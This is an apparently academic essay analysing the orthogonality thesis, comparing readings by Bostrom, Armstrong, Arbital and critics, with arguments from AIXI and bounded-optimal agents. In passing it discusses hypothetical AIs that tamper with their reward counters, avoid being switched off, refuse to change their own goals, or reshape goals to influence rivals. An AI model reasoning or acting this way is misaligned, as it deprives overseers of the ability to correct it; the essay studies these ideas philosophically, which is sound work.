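A weaker claim sometimes goes by the same name. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the thesis roughly as the claim that training a very intelligent system "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals". This requires only that, for each goal, at least one possible intelligent mind lacks it. If every superintelligence had to want either to cure disease or to win praise, neither goal would be guaranteed, but (a) would be false for nearly every goal. The weaker claim is still enough to refute the view that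 a superintelligence must be good.

### Who asserts which claim

Bostrom asserts (a), since each point on his graph is a possible agent. He argues that agents usually have a reason to prevent changes to their final goals, because those goals are more likely to be achieved if the agent still has them later, so his phrase "freely vary" probably doesn't mean that a single mind can move around the graph. He also mentions a version of (b) as one way the thesis might be true. If somebody could build an arbitrarily intelligent system to pursue any given goal, the thesis would hold even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves.

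Armstrong is more explicit. He treats the thesis as a claim about "possible states" and declines to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense", which he thinks would be hard to define. He does accept (b) for imagined AIs that have a utility function, a separate component that scores outcomes by how much the AI values them. The thesis is "trivially true" for these designs because programmers could replace one function with another. Neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no such component, so he then argues for the thesis without relying on it.

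Armstrong also points out that someone who rejects the thesis has to hold that, for some goal $G$, "there cannot exist any efficient real-world algorithm" with that goal. In the table, this would be a column with no "accepts". A critic who shows that one particular kind of mind can't have a goal has found only one "refuses" in that column.

Arbital's entry likewise asserts (a) "over the whole design space" and rejects (c). Its counterexample is AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal.

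*Architectural Wisdom* is harder to classify. Its wording of the thesis could express (a) or (d), but a nearby sentence, "Intelligence accepts a goal and optimizes within it", sounds more like (c). The paper argues that intelligence does not imply wisdom. Reading (a) is more than enough for that argument, which requires only one possible system that is intelligent and unwise.

Heylighen objects to what he calls an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so he concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". That is a good objection to (c). But evolved organisms are only some of the possible designs, and a mind of another design may accept a goal that all of them refuse.

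Some criticism concerns how goals change over time. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, consider an AI whose utility function other agents can partly observe. Such an AI may have a reason to change the function so that the others treat it better, and in fierce competition many AIs might end up with nearly the same function. They present this as a conflict with a "strong" orthogonality thesis, because an AI's intelligence would influence which changes it made. Bostrom had already listed such signalling among the reasons an agent might change its own goals. If competition pushed every AI towards the same few goals, (d) would be doubtful for AIs in that situation. But (a) would be unaffected, because an AI that abandons a goal had it beforehand, and an AI with no rivals need not abandon it.

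### Claims about methods that people could use

Arbital's entry defines three further claims in a passage near the end that is marked as a comment. All three concern the methods of building advanced AI that are feasible for humans.

- Value loadability: at least one feasible method accepts whatever goal people put in.
- Implementation dependence: the feasible methods are varied enough that some yield AIs whose values align with ours and some yield AIs whose values don't.
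- Pragmatic inevitability: there is some goal $G$ such that almost all feasible methods produce an agent that behaves as if it were optimising $G$, "perhaps among others".

Value loadability is a version of (b), with methods in place of designs and "can" in the practical sense. A method that picked a goal by lottery could produce any goal, but nobody could use it to load a goal of their choice. Willer's *Two Puzzles about Ability Can* describes Mary, who is good enough at darts to hit the board but not any particular part of it. A dart that hits the board must land in the top or bottom half, yet she can't hit either half at will. Similarly, a laboratory might be able to build an AI with some goal without being able to choose which one.

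Implementation dependence requires less than value loadability. Suppose the only feasible methods were those for building the Copy and the Pupil, and that the doctor's values are good and a craving for praise is not. Implementation dependence would then be true, but value loadability would be false because each method would yield one fixed goal. Value loadability implies implementation dependence if an aligned goal is among those people could put in. People would also have to be able to describe that goal, so Arbital's entry treats finding a loadable design and describing a good goal as separate tasks.

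According to the same notes, implementation dependence is the core of the argument that aligning AI with human values is both necessary and possible, and (a) alone can't support that conclusion.

The notes wrongly treat implementation dependence as a refutation of pragmatic inevitability. Suppose almost all feasible methods produce an AI that wants to survive, but only some of these AIs also care about people. Then both claims would be true. They could both be true even if $G$ were something terrible, since "almost all" allows for a few methods that avoid it. A forecast that AIs will want to survive therefore needs evidence about the methods, but their variety does not refute it.

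### Goals that the thesis leaves out

At the start of his defence of the thesis, Armstrong writes, "The Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false." Some goals are incompatible with some levels of intelligence, and the thesis is worth having only if it still makes a substantial claim once those goals are excluded.

He first excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to prove the Gödel statement for a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement for a consistent system of reasoning that includes basic arithmetic is a truth that the system can't prove. As the agent becomes more intelligent, so does that version, and the statement to be proved changes.

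A simpler example is an agent that wants to be much less efficient. It won't stay intelligent for long, and Armstrong finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent. But (a) requires only that such an agent be possible, even if it stays intelligent for only a minute and had to be built already intelligent. So this exception matters mostly to claims about how minds develop. The exclusion is also wider than it needs to be, because it covers the goal of becoming as intelligent as possible, which a highly intelligent agent could easily have.

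This exception might extend to more goals, because an AI is part of the world it acts on and its picture of the world has to include itself. *Self Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this self-reference limits which goals an arbitrarily intelligent agent can pursue. A commenter objected that the thesis claims only that goals and intelligence can "in principle" be independent. That objection isn't enough, because if self-reference made a goal unworkable for every highly intelligent mind, the goal would be unworkable in principle. A better reply is that Armstrong excludes only goals that refer to intelligence "intrinsically". An agent may have to think about itself to make paperclips, but it still wants only paperclips. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, included self-referential contradictions among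 four lines of criticism and judged the criticisms "far from conclusive".

Armstrong also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to check. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests measuring a goal's complexity by the length of its shortest description. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ descriptions of at most $n$ bits, but infinitely many goals (make exactly one paperclip, exactly two, and so on), so a mind with a fixed amount of memory has room for only finitely many of them.

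The 2014 blog post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* similarly argues that the constraints on Bostrom's thesis exclude such large regions of possible goals that they defeat the thesis. It notes that Bostrom called these constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the adjective from his 2014 book.

Whether they do depends on the order of "every" and "some". Claim (a) allows a different mind for each goal. If logic is the only limit, there is no largest possible memory, so every goal with a finite description fits into some mind. Claim (b) requires a single design for all goals, and no design with a fixed memory can provide that. There is a memory limit that applies to every mind only if the speaker also holds the laws of nature fixed. Under that limit, "more or less any" could sensibly mean any goal that somebody could write down in a reasonable space, which includes every goal that people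 argue about. It can't mean "most goals, by count", because nearly all of the infinitely many goals would be too long to store. Agents can also refer to a long goal indirectly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's entry, gives the example of wanting "whatever is written in the envelope over there".

Self-contradictory goals are a less clear case. Arbital's entry gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Nobody could work towards this, however well paid, so the entry does not count it against the thesis. Armstrong, by contrast, thinks an intelligent agent could have the goal of disproving *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", within classical logic. The agent would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. The two positions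 differ over whether having a goal requires any prospect of progress towards it. Either way, excluding these goals barely weakens the thesis, because no AI will ever achieve one.

The last exception, also from Arbital, is for goals that demand a particular way of thinking and not just a result. Its example is making paperclips "for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". Without this exception, the thesis would be easy to refute, since a mind whose goal was never to plan could hardly be a skilled planner. But some goals of this kind are important. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent motivated by certain values, such as compassion. People who want an AI to be kind may want kindness to motivate it, and not just the results that kindness usually brings. Such a goal may be compatible with high intelligence, but an argument that covers only goals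 about results does not show that it is.

A sceptic commenting on Arbital's entry suspects that exclusions like these leave the thesis "true-but-useless". Defenders told the sceptic that circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, don't count as goals. The sceptic expects that a better understanding of intelligence would exclude more goals. If "any goal" came to mean "any goal that a powerful agent can have", the thesis would be a tautology. Another commenter replied that arguments based on the thesis need only a few of the remaining cases, such as a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser, neither of which has circular preferences.

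The sceptic is right about the tautology, but the exclusions described here don't produce one. We can tell that a goal contradicts itself, or takes five planets to write down, without first finding out which goals intelligent minds can have, so the claim about the remaining goals could still be false.

Counting exceptions is also a poor guide to how much they matter. Christiano comments that if the thesis is false, it seems much more likely to fail for "human values" than for paperclips, and that most plausible failures would be bad news. The claim that highly intelligent minds could have "more or less any" goal would still be true if they could have every goal except good ones.

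## Is it logically possible for any goal to go with high intelligence?

The logical reading of the orthogonality thesis requires only that, for more or less every final goal, the idea of a highly intelligent agent with that goal contains no contradiction. Even this needs an argument, because there could be a contradiction that no one has noticed.

### Water without hydrogen

The sentence "This glass contains water but no hydrogen" does not contradict itself. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it contains hydrogen, so they could not have learned this from the word's meaning. Yet many philosophers, following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, hold that the sentence could not be true, because water is H₂O, and if some other clear, drinkable liquid had filled the oceans, it would only have resembled water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties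 of Modality* (2012) gives gold as another example. A substance without atomic number 79 would not be gold, however much it looked like gold, but people could learn gold's atomic number only by experiment.

Water without hydrogen is therefore logically possible, because it is consistent with what "water" means, but on this view it is metaphysically impossible, because it conflicts with what water is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) pictures the usual view as three nested ovals, with physical possibility innermost, then metaphysical, then logical. Some philosophers merge two of the ovals. David Chalmers, for example, thinks that logical and metaphysical possibility coincide.

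Conceivability is different again, because it depends on what someone can imagine. A novelist can describe a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, and readers will easily follow the plot, even though Euclid proved that there is no such number.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" the way we use "corkscrew", for anything that does a certain job. If a being predicts and plans superbly, it is intelligent in his sense, and no discovery about its inner nature could show otherwise. A critic might object that intelligence is like water, and that research will one day reveal a hidden nature that rules out wanting only paperclips. But "water" names a particular stuff, whatever that stuff turns out to be, and "intelligence" in Bostrom's sense does not. So the gap between logical and metaphysical possibility makes little difference to his thesis. "Goal" is less clear, since some people think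 that only a conscious being can really want anything. Bostrom's defenders can avoid that dispute by talking instead about the result that an agent selects all its plans to bring about.

### Imagining a paperclip maximiser

The simplest argument for the logical reading goes like this:

> We can conceive of a superintelligence that wants only paperclips. Whatever we can conceive of is possible. So a superintelligence that wants only paperclips is possible.

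Bostrom comes close to the first premise when he writes that one can "easily conceive" of an AI whose sole goal is to count the sand on Boracay. The novel about the largest prime shows that the second premise is false as it stands. *The Epistemology of Modality* describes a more careful version by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. On his account, you can conceive of something if you can imagine a world that you think would make it true. Being able to conceive of something is evidence that it is possible, but further reasoning may overturn that evidence.

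The strength of the evidence depends on the case. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen compares this kind of judgement to eyesight, which is less reliable for objects further away. We can trust our judgement about whether the sofa could have stood against the other wall, but he thinks we should suspend judgement about exotic cases, of which transparent iron is a standard example. It is easy to picture a see-through bar and call it iron, but any impossibility would lie in how the atoms would have to be arranged to let light through, which the picture leaves out.

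Most people who try to imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximiser probably picture a vast factory and add that the machine in charge is brilliant. They have not imagined its thoughts in any detail, and could hardly do so. They could picture the same factory even if brilliance conflicted with the goal, so conceivability on its own is weak evidence that the two are compatible. To give stronger evidence, a defender of the thesis has to describe how the mind works in enough detail that a contradiction would show up.

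### A million bits

Another argument relies on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible minds, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Arbital's entry points out that each of these minds is a chance for "some mind has this property" to be true and for "no mind has this property" to be false.

But a huge number of possible minds doesn't show that one of them has a given property if that property is contradictory. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of a million bits, and none of them has both an even and an odd number of ones. The argument works only if high intelligence and the goal are compatible, which is the point in dispute. Arbital's entry calls the argument "exceptionally generic" and recommends it mainly to correct the habit of thinking of AIs as a strange foreign tribe who must like having fun as we do.

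The entry also considers the objection that the argument proves too much. If the number of possible minds shows that some superintelligence wants only paperclips, it should also show that some superintelligence believes that 2 + 2 = 5. The entry largely concedes this. It says that, for anyone who does not already accept the thesis, the number of possible minds supports at best an "ultraweak" version, in which minds that want paperclips exist somewhere but may be feeble or badly hampered.

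The objection defeats the argument from size, but the thesis can survive it, because believing that 2 + 2 = 5 makes a mind's predictions go wrong and wanting paperclips doesn't. A mind with that false belief is surely possible, since people believe all sorts of false things, but there is a problem with supposing that it is also highly intelligent. If it puts two apples in a bag with two others, it will expect to take out five, and it will make similar errors when it plans a budget or designs a bridge. Since intelligence includes skill at prediction, the belief makes the mind less intelligent. The mind could recite "2 + 2 = 5" and never use it in a calculation, but then it is doubtful that it believes it.

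Arbital's entry adds that beliefs and goals respond differently to scrutiny. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green has a reason to check with a sensor and change its mind if the sensor shows blue. An agent that wants paperclips has no comparable reason to make that desire depend on a sensor reading, because it would not expect doing so to produce more paperclips.

### Would knowing what is good make an agent want it?

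The idea that goals and beliefs differ in this way owes much to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. He observed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. He also wrote that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger. Arbital's entry applies the distinction to the paperclip maximiser. "How many paperclips would this action produce?" is a question of fact, and so is "Which action would produce the most?" An agent could answer only questions like these, always take the action that produces the most paperclips, and never form a view about what it ought to do. If it took you apart for your atoms, it would not be doing so because it disagreed with you about the value of human life.

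This argument depends only on the claim that an agent can settle questions of fact without first settling questions of value, as you can find out whether it is sunny before deciding whether you should go outside. That claim is weaker than Hume's more famous one that no "ought" follows from an "is". A good investigator does have to decide which facts are worth finding out, which looks like a judgement of value, but a paperclip maximiser can decide this by ranking its experiments by how many paperclips the results would help it make.

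Hume also held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and that some desire is always needed as well. Bostrom brings this in to block an argument that would otherwise threaten the thesis:

> 1. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know what is morally good.
> 2. Any agent that knows what is morally good wants to bring it about.
> 3. So any sufficiently intelligent agent would want to bring about what is morally good.

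If both premises were necessary truths, no superintelligence could care only about paperclips. Hume's view rules out the second premise, but it is controversial. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, contrast it with Immanuel Kant's view that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Bostrom therefore offers three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

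The agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral ones. This would explain how it could spend its life making paperclips, but it doesn't fully save the thesis. If the agent also wants what is good for its own sake, even weakly, then paperclips are not its only final goal, whereas Bostrom's examples are agents with a single goal.

Alternatively, great intelligence might not bring the moral beliefs with it, in which case the first premise is false. Bostrom suggests that an agent could plan flawlessly but lack some other faculty it would need to grasp moral facts fully. This is a better reply, but a superintelligence that wanted to manipulate people would have to model their moral thinking closely, and could probably predict what any moral philosopher would say about any case. Anyone who accepts the second premise and uses this reply has to say that such an agent still does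 not really know what is good.

Finally, the agent might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to what we call beliefs and desires, so neither premise applies to it. But without an example of such an agent, this reply assumes the possibility it is meant to defend.

The second premise is a form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation are connected by their nature. Most versions of internalism are compatible with the thesis. According to Arbital's entry, philosophers today usually mean roughly that when I call an act right, part of my claim is that it motivates me. A paperclip maximiser can satisfy that condition by never sincerely calling anything right. The thesis conflicts only with what the entry calls "universalist moral internalism", the view that what is right must motivate every being that understands it.

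The entry lists several ways for universalists to respond to the paperclip maximiser. Some universalists deny that the agent is possible, saying either that its description contains a hidden flaw or that an agent unmoved by morality must be worse at predicting or planning. They must then identify the flaw, or the task the agent would fail at. Others say that the agent isn't truly intelligent, or doesn't truly understand morality. They may still accept every fact about what it can predict and do, in which case the agent remains possible and only our description of it changes. The entry also mentions nihilism, the conclusion that nothing is right because nothing motivates everyone. A nihilist of this kind has already accepted that the paperclip maximiser is possible.

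### Irrational ends

Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays leads to a different objection. The man has his facts right. He knows that an operation would hurt more on Tuesday than on Wednesday, and that he is the one who would suffer. Parfit calls his indifference "a bare fact" about him. If his preference is still irrational, then perhaps a truly intelligent being could not have it, and the same might be true of a desire for nothing but paperclips.

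But anyone who calls the man irrational concedes that he is possible, since people can't be faulted for a preference that nobody could have. So the objection also needs the claim that an intelligent being can't have irrational ends. That claim follows only if intelligence is defined to include more than it does in Bostrom's definition.

The man does have a planning problem. On Monday he chooses agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about his pain in the normal way and would pay a good deal to switch. Over a year, he wastes a lot of money on cancelled operations. Still, he can predict all this, and on Monday he can pay the surgeon to ignore whatever he says the next day. He pursues the aims he has at each moment with great skill, though they conflict with one another. A paperclip maximiser wants the same thing every day and has no such conflict, so in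 this respect Bostrom defended his thesis with a harder case than he needed.

Müller and Cannon develop the richer notion of intelligence by distinguishing instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but think that extending it to general intelligence would need "very substantial new arguments". A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a poor way to spend a life, so Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a superintelligence from reaching a similar conclusion about its own goal.

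Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. In stories about dangerous AI, such a system could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and might even consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but it would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because a mind that can think far enough beyond the game to consider bank robbery should also be able to question the point of the game.

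The answer depends partly on how we define general intelligence. If an agent counts as generally intelligent only when it gives up bad goals, then the thesis is false of general intelligence by definition. But Müller and Cannon also make the substantive claim that a mind with a wide enough view of the world would be able to criticise its own goals.

Their evidence is that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals, which shows that an intelligent being can revise its goals. To refute the logical reading, they would need to show that every highly intelligent being must do so, or at least must give up certain goals when it does. An agent could also reflect and change nothing. If a paperclip maximiser reviewed its goal by asking which goal would lead to the most paperclips, it would normally keep the one it had.

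Müller and Cannon consider one such defence, that reflecting on goals is impossible because any goal is as good as any other. They reply that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor justified such relativism. But the thesis doesn't need it. Even if some goals really are better than others, an agent may be able to report which ones people think are better, and why, without using that information to choose its own. As Arbital's entry says, we can't learn what is justified from watching an agent that never considers justification.

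### An agent defined in one line

The best argument for the logical reading uses a full description of an agent, AIXI. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. At each step, AIXI performs an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is just a number. In chess, for example, the reward could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

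AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and discards each program as soon as the program's output fails to match. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole decision rule in one line. In simplified form, AIXI chooses the action

$$a^* \;=\; \arg\max_{a} \sum_{q\ \text{fits the past}} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R_q(a).$$

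Here $q$ stands for a program that matches everything observed so far, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. $R_q(a)$ is the total reward AIXI would collect over the rest of its life if $q$ were the true environment and AIXI took action $a$ now, and then kept choosing by the same rule. The factor $2^{-\ell(q)}$ halves a program's weight for each extra bit, so simpler explanations count more.

Suppose that AIXI has one step left, that only two programs fit the past, and that it can pull a left or a right lever. Under the 3-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. Under the 5-bit program, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 3. The left lever scores $2^{-3}\times 1 = 0.125$ and the right lever scores $2^{-5}\times 3 \approx 0.094$, so AIXI pulls the left one. If the right lever's reward under the 5-bit program were 5 instead of 3, that lever would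 score about 0.156, and AIXI would pull it instead.

Nothing in the rule depends on what the reward is a reward for. Someone could link it to paperclips, to cured patients or to grains of sand, and the rule would stay the same. This suggests an argument:

The rule is well defined whatever the reward signal tracks, and an agent that follows the rule is highly intelligent. So for any reward signal, a highly intelligent agent that pursues it is logically possible.

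A theorem supports the second premise, though it is more limited than people sometimes suppose. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI gets the highest expected reward on average across all environments that a computer could simulate, though not the highest reward in every one. Simpler environments count for more in that average. The result assumes that the environment is computable and that someone has specified how far ahead the agent looks, or how much less it values later rewards.

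AIXI can do badly in some known ways. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that agents of this type typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), badly chosen starting weights can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, although extra exploration can reduce the problem. These faults would be serious in a design for a real machine, but they matter much less here because the logical reading requires only one possible world where AIXI does well, with a computable environment and sensible starting weights. The faults also don't depend on whether the reward tracks paperclips or cures.

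The first premise is true but covers less than "any goal". AIXI maximizes reward, so an AIXI whose reward came from a paperclip counter would aim for a high reading on the counter, and might tamper with the counter to get one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remove the reward signal. Their agent assigns a value to each whole history of actions and observations. They prove that a best way of acting exists if these values are continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to them.

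They also give an example of what can go wrong without continuity. An agent that lives forever receives $1 - 1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5, pressing at step 100 earns 0.99, and never pressing earns nothing. Whatever step the agent picks, the next one would be better, so no plan is best. This goal therefore has no perfect agent, but it could still have a highly intelligent one, since pressing at step 1,000,000 would earn only a millionth less than the upper limit of 1.

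Even Wyeth and Hutter's agent values only its own actions and observations, so it would rate a convincing film of paperclips as highly as real paperclips. An agent that cared about the paperclips themselves would have to score each program $q$ by the number of paperclips in the world that $q$ describes. Nobody knows how to write a test that finds the paperclips in an arbitrary program, but logical possibility doesn't require anyone to know how. If there is a fact about how many paperclips each of these worlds contains, then a function that assigns the right number to each program exists. An agent that used this function would be as well defined as AIXI if the count were capped at some huge number and the agent's lifespan were limited.

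These agents supply the detail missing from the picture of the factory. They also give Bostrom an example of a mind that can have moral knowledge without being motivated by it. Some of the programs AIXI considers contain simulated moral philosophers, and it could predict their arguments as well as it predicts anything else. The arguments would affect its choices only by changing the reward it expected. A universalist about moral motivation can say that AIXI doesn't understand those arguments, but that would not show a contradiction in its decision rule.

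AIXI is also a counterexample to the substantive claim in Müller and Cannon's argument, at least as a claim about all possible minds. They agree with earlier writers that AIXI cannot revise its reward function. Yet it considers every computable way the world could be, including those in which it can bribe its opponent or someone can turn it off. The line between the thoughts that influence AIXI and those that don't is not arbitrary, because a thought influences it exactly when it bears on future reward.

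A critic can still deny that AIXI is intelligent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, another exposition of the theory, starts from the claim that every task requiring intelligence can naturally be described as maximising some expected utility. Someone who thinks intelligence includes working out what deserves to be maximised will reject that claim, and no theorem about AIXI will change their mind. But they would be rejecting a definition of intelligence, and an agent that achieves its aims better than any other, on average across all computable environments, is logically possible whether or not we call it intelligent.

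AIXI is a specification that no computer could carry out exactly. At best, longer and longer calculations could approach its choices. It also stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game, because it can consider only computable things and is not computable itself. Neither fact involves a contradiction. The processor in world $w_1$ of the six-world model, which completes infinitely many steps in a second, might be able to run AIXI. Our laws of nature seem to allow no such processor, so AIXI does not settle whether an agent with limited memory and time could combine great intelligence with any goal.

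## Do the laws of nature and the limits of computation allow it?

Any machine that could really exist has a limited memory, a limited supply of energy and a limited time in which to decide what to do. On the nomological reading, the orthogonality thesis claims that such machines can still combine high intelligence with nearly any final goal. Write $\Diamond_L$ for "in some world with our laws of nature". Then for nearly every goal $g$, and every level of intelligence $i$ that some physical agent could reach,

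$$\Diamond_L\,\exists x\,\big(\text{finite}(x)\wedge\text{intelligence}(x)=i\wedge\text{goal}(x)=g\big).$$

The agent is possible in this sense if a distant civilisation could build it, or if it could form by a freak accident, even if nobody knows how to build it.

Whatever exists is physically possible, so some cases need no argument. Armstrong begins his paper with great scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and adds a few who did evil, such as Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. Their existence proves the thesis for their own goals at their own levels of intelligence. But none of them wanted only paperclips, and none was a superintelligence, so the thesis needs other support for goals and intelligence outside the human range.

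### An unlimited designer

Armstrong gets from ideal agents to real ones with a thought experiment. Imagine an agent like AIXI, with unlimited computing power and some goal $G$, and give it the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue $G$ there. It would choose the most effective design. The designer itself is impossible, but Armstrong thinks this doesn't matter, because if the designer would succeed, then the machine it designs can exist. The argument has three premises:

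> 1. Of all the machines that physics allows using a given amount of matter, energy and time, at least one is as good at achieving $G$ as any other.
> 2. That machine is highly intelligent.
> 3. That machine has $G$ as its final goal.
>
> So physics allows a highly intelligent machine with the final goal $G$.

The claim that a best machine exists is easy to defend. A computer with $n$ bits of memory can hold at most $2^n$ different programs, and any finite list of scores has a highest score. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed building the theory of AI on this idea. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same hardware and in the same surroundings. If $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the finite set of programs that hardware $M$ can run, and $V_G(\ell)$ measures how well program $\ell$ achieves $G$, the best program is

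$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell\,\in\,\mathcal{L}_M} V_G(\ell).$$

Armstrong's designer only works out which program this is. The program exists whether or not anyone looks for it.

But the best machine for a goal need not be intelligent. Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with an automated mail-sorting facility, and the best program for sorting mail is not very intelligent. They judge an agent by its behaviour and do not require it to think. Intelligence can help much more with open-ended goals such as making paperclips, but even then the best possible machine might not be intelligent. Someone who denies the thesis believes that every physically possible machine devoted to $G$ is fairly stupid, including the best one, which is the one the designer would produce. The argument therefore assumes that an intelligent machine devoted to $G$ is possible, which is what it is meant to show.

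The machine also might not have $G$ as its final goal. The designer cares about results, so it might choose a machine that craves praise and makes paperclips to get it. Armstrong avoids this problem by using a loose definition, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By that definition, making paperclips is one of the machine's goals, but it still isn't the final goal.

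One way to support the claim about intelligence is to show that nothing unintelligent could do the job. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes an agent's competence by its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent and its maximum depth of goal, which is roughly how many stages a task may have. The paper concludes that agents that are competent across a wide range of such goals must contain a model of their world. Turning a planet into paperclips would involve a huge variety of tasks with many stages, so a machine that could do it would presumably understand a great deal. But we learn from this only what a competent paperclip maximiser would be like if there were one.

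Armstrong gives a better argument later in his paper. He uses "Oracle" to mean a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. A much simpler agent that wants $G$ could ask an Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then take the one that best achieves $G$. Together, they would form a superintelligent agent with the goal $G$. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible has to explain why an Oracle is impossible or why nobody could use its answers in this way. The first is hard to explain, since every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. Unlike the story of the designer, this argument describes a mechanism that would make the agent intelligent.

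### Seven things a denier must accept

According to Armstrong, anyone who rejects the thesis must hold that for some goal $G$:

1. No efficient algorithm with the goal $G$ can exist in the real world.
2. A being with the goal $G$ and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and extensive knowledge of AI.
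4. A human society with plenty of resources and a strong motive to achieve $G$ could not achieve it. (Here the society itself counts as the algorithm.)
5. The same goes for every possible alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could train a highly efficient agent to pursue $G$.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one.

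Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", and thinks the fourth contradicts everything we know about human nature. He says the later claims all follow from the first, so they are not separate reasons to believe the thesis. They serve to illustrate what someone who denies the thesis would have to accept.

A denial this sweeping can still be correct. Much the same claims are true of perpetual motion machines. No designer could build one, however clever, and neither could a human society with a million years to try or any society of aliens. But we know which laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, and nobody has found a law that rules out intelligent paperclip maximisers. This is a good reason to doubt the denial, though not proof that it is wrong.

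The fourth claim doesn't clearly follow from the first, either. Armstrong suggests that a society could be motivated by a powerful being that offers great rewards for success and threatens destruction for failure. But a society that pursues $G$ to avoid destruction has survival as its final goal. A denier can agree that frightened people would do almost anything and still hold that no efficient agent could want $G$ for its own sake.

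Bostrom's "more or less any" allows for exceptions, so a single goal of this kind would not refute his thesis on the nomological reading. A critic would need to show that there is a large class of such goals.

### Aliens who pay for paperclips

Arbital's entry, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, addresses the difference between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means. Suppose aliens credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would still grow food and eat it, because starving people make no paperclips, and we would do scientific research if it led to better factories. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that simply likes paperclips could reason the same way without being paid.

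Yudkowsky states the thesis in a weak and a strong form. The weak form claims that some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips, because that goal is tractable, meaning that the problem of how to achieve it is not hopelessly hard to solve. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated, inefficient or blind to facts about itself. He describes the agent as being "as tractable as the goal".

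Some goals are hopeless for everyone. In one of his examples, the goal is to make the SHA-512 output for the entire quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard procedure that scrambles any data into a string of 512 bits that nobody can predict without running it. We couldn't achieve this goal for any amount of money, so an agent that wanted it would also fail, and its failure would not count against the thesis.

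The thought experiment compares a superintelligence that makes paperclips for pay with one that makes them because it wants them. The strong form of the claim is false if the one that wants paperclips has to be less capable. For example, the paid superintelligence could admit that paperclips are pointless and carry on working, but the other might need a blind spot to stop it from noticing this, and the blind spot might hamper the rest of its thinking.

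The story of the aliens makes it very plausible that planning for paperclips is no harder than planning for anything else. But the people in the story have ordinary human goals, so it can't show that a mind with paperclips as its final goal would need no blind spot. Yudkowsky recognizes this. He says it would count against the thesis if an agent had special difficulty making sure it kept wanting paperclips, and he argues separately that an agent would have no such difficulty.

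### Gandhi's pill

Suppose you offer Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. If he knows what it does, he will refuse, because he expects that he would then kill people, and he doesn't want anyone to be killed. For the same reason, Yudkowsky argues, a paperclip maximiser that could rewrite its own program would not give itself a kinder goal. With that goal it would make fewer paperclips, and it makes the choice while it still wants paperclips.

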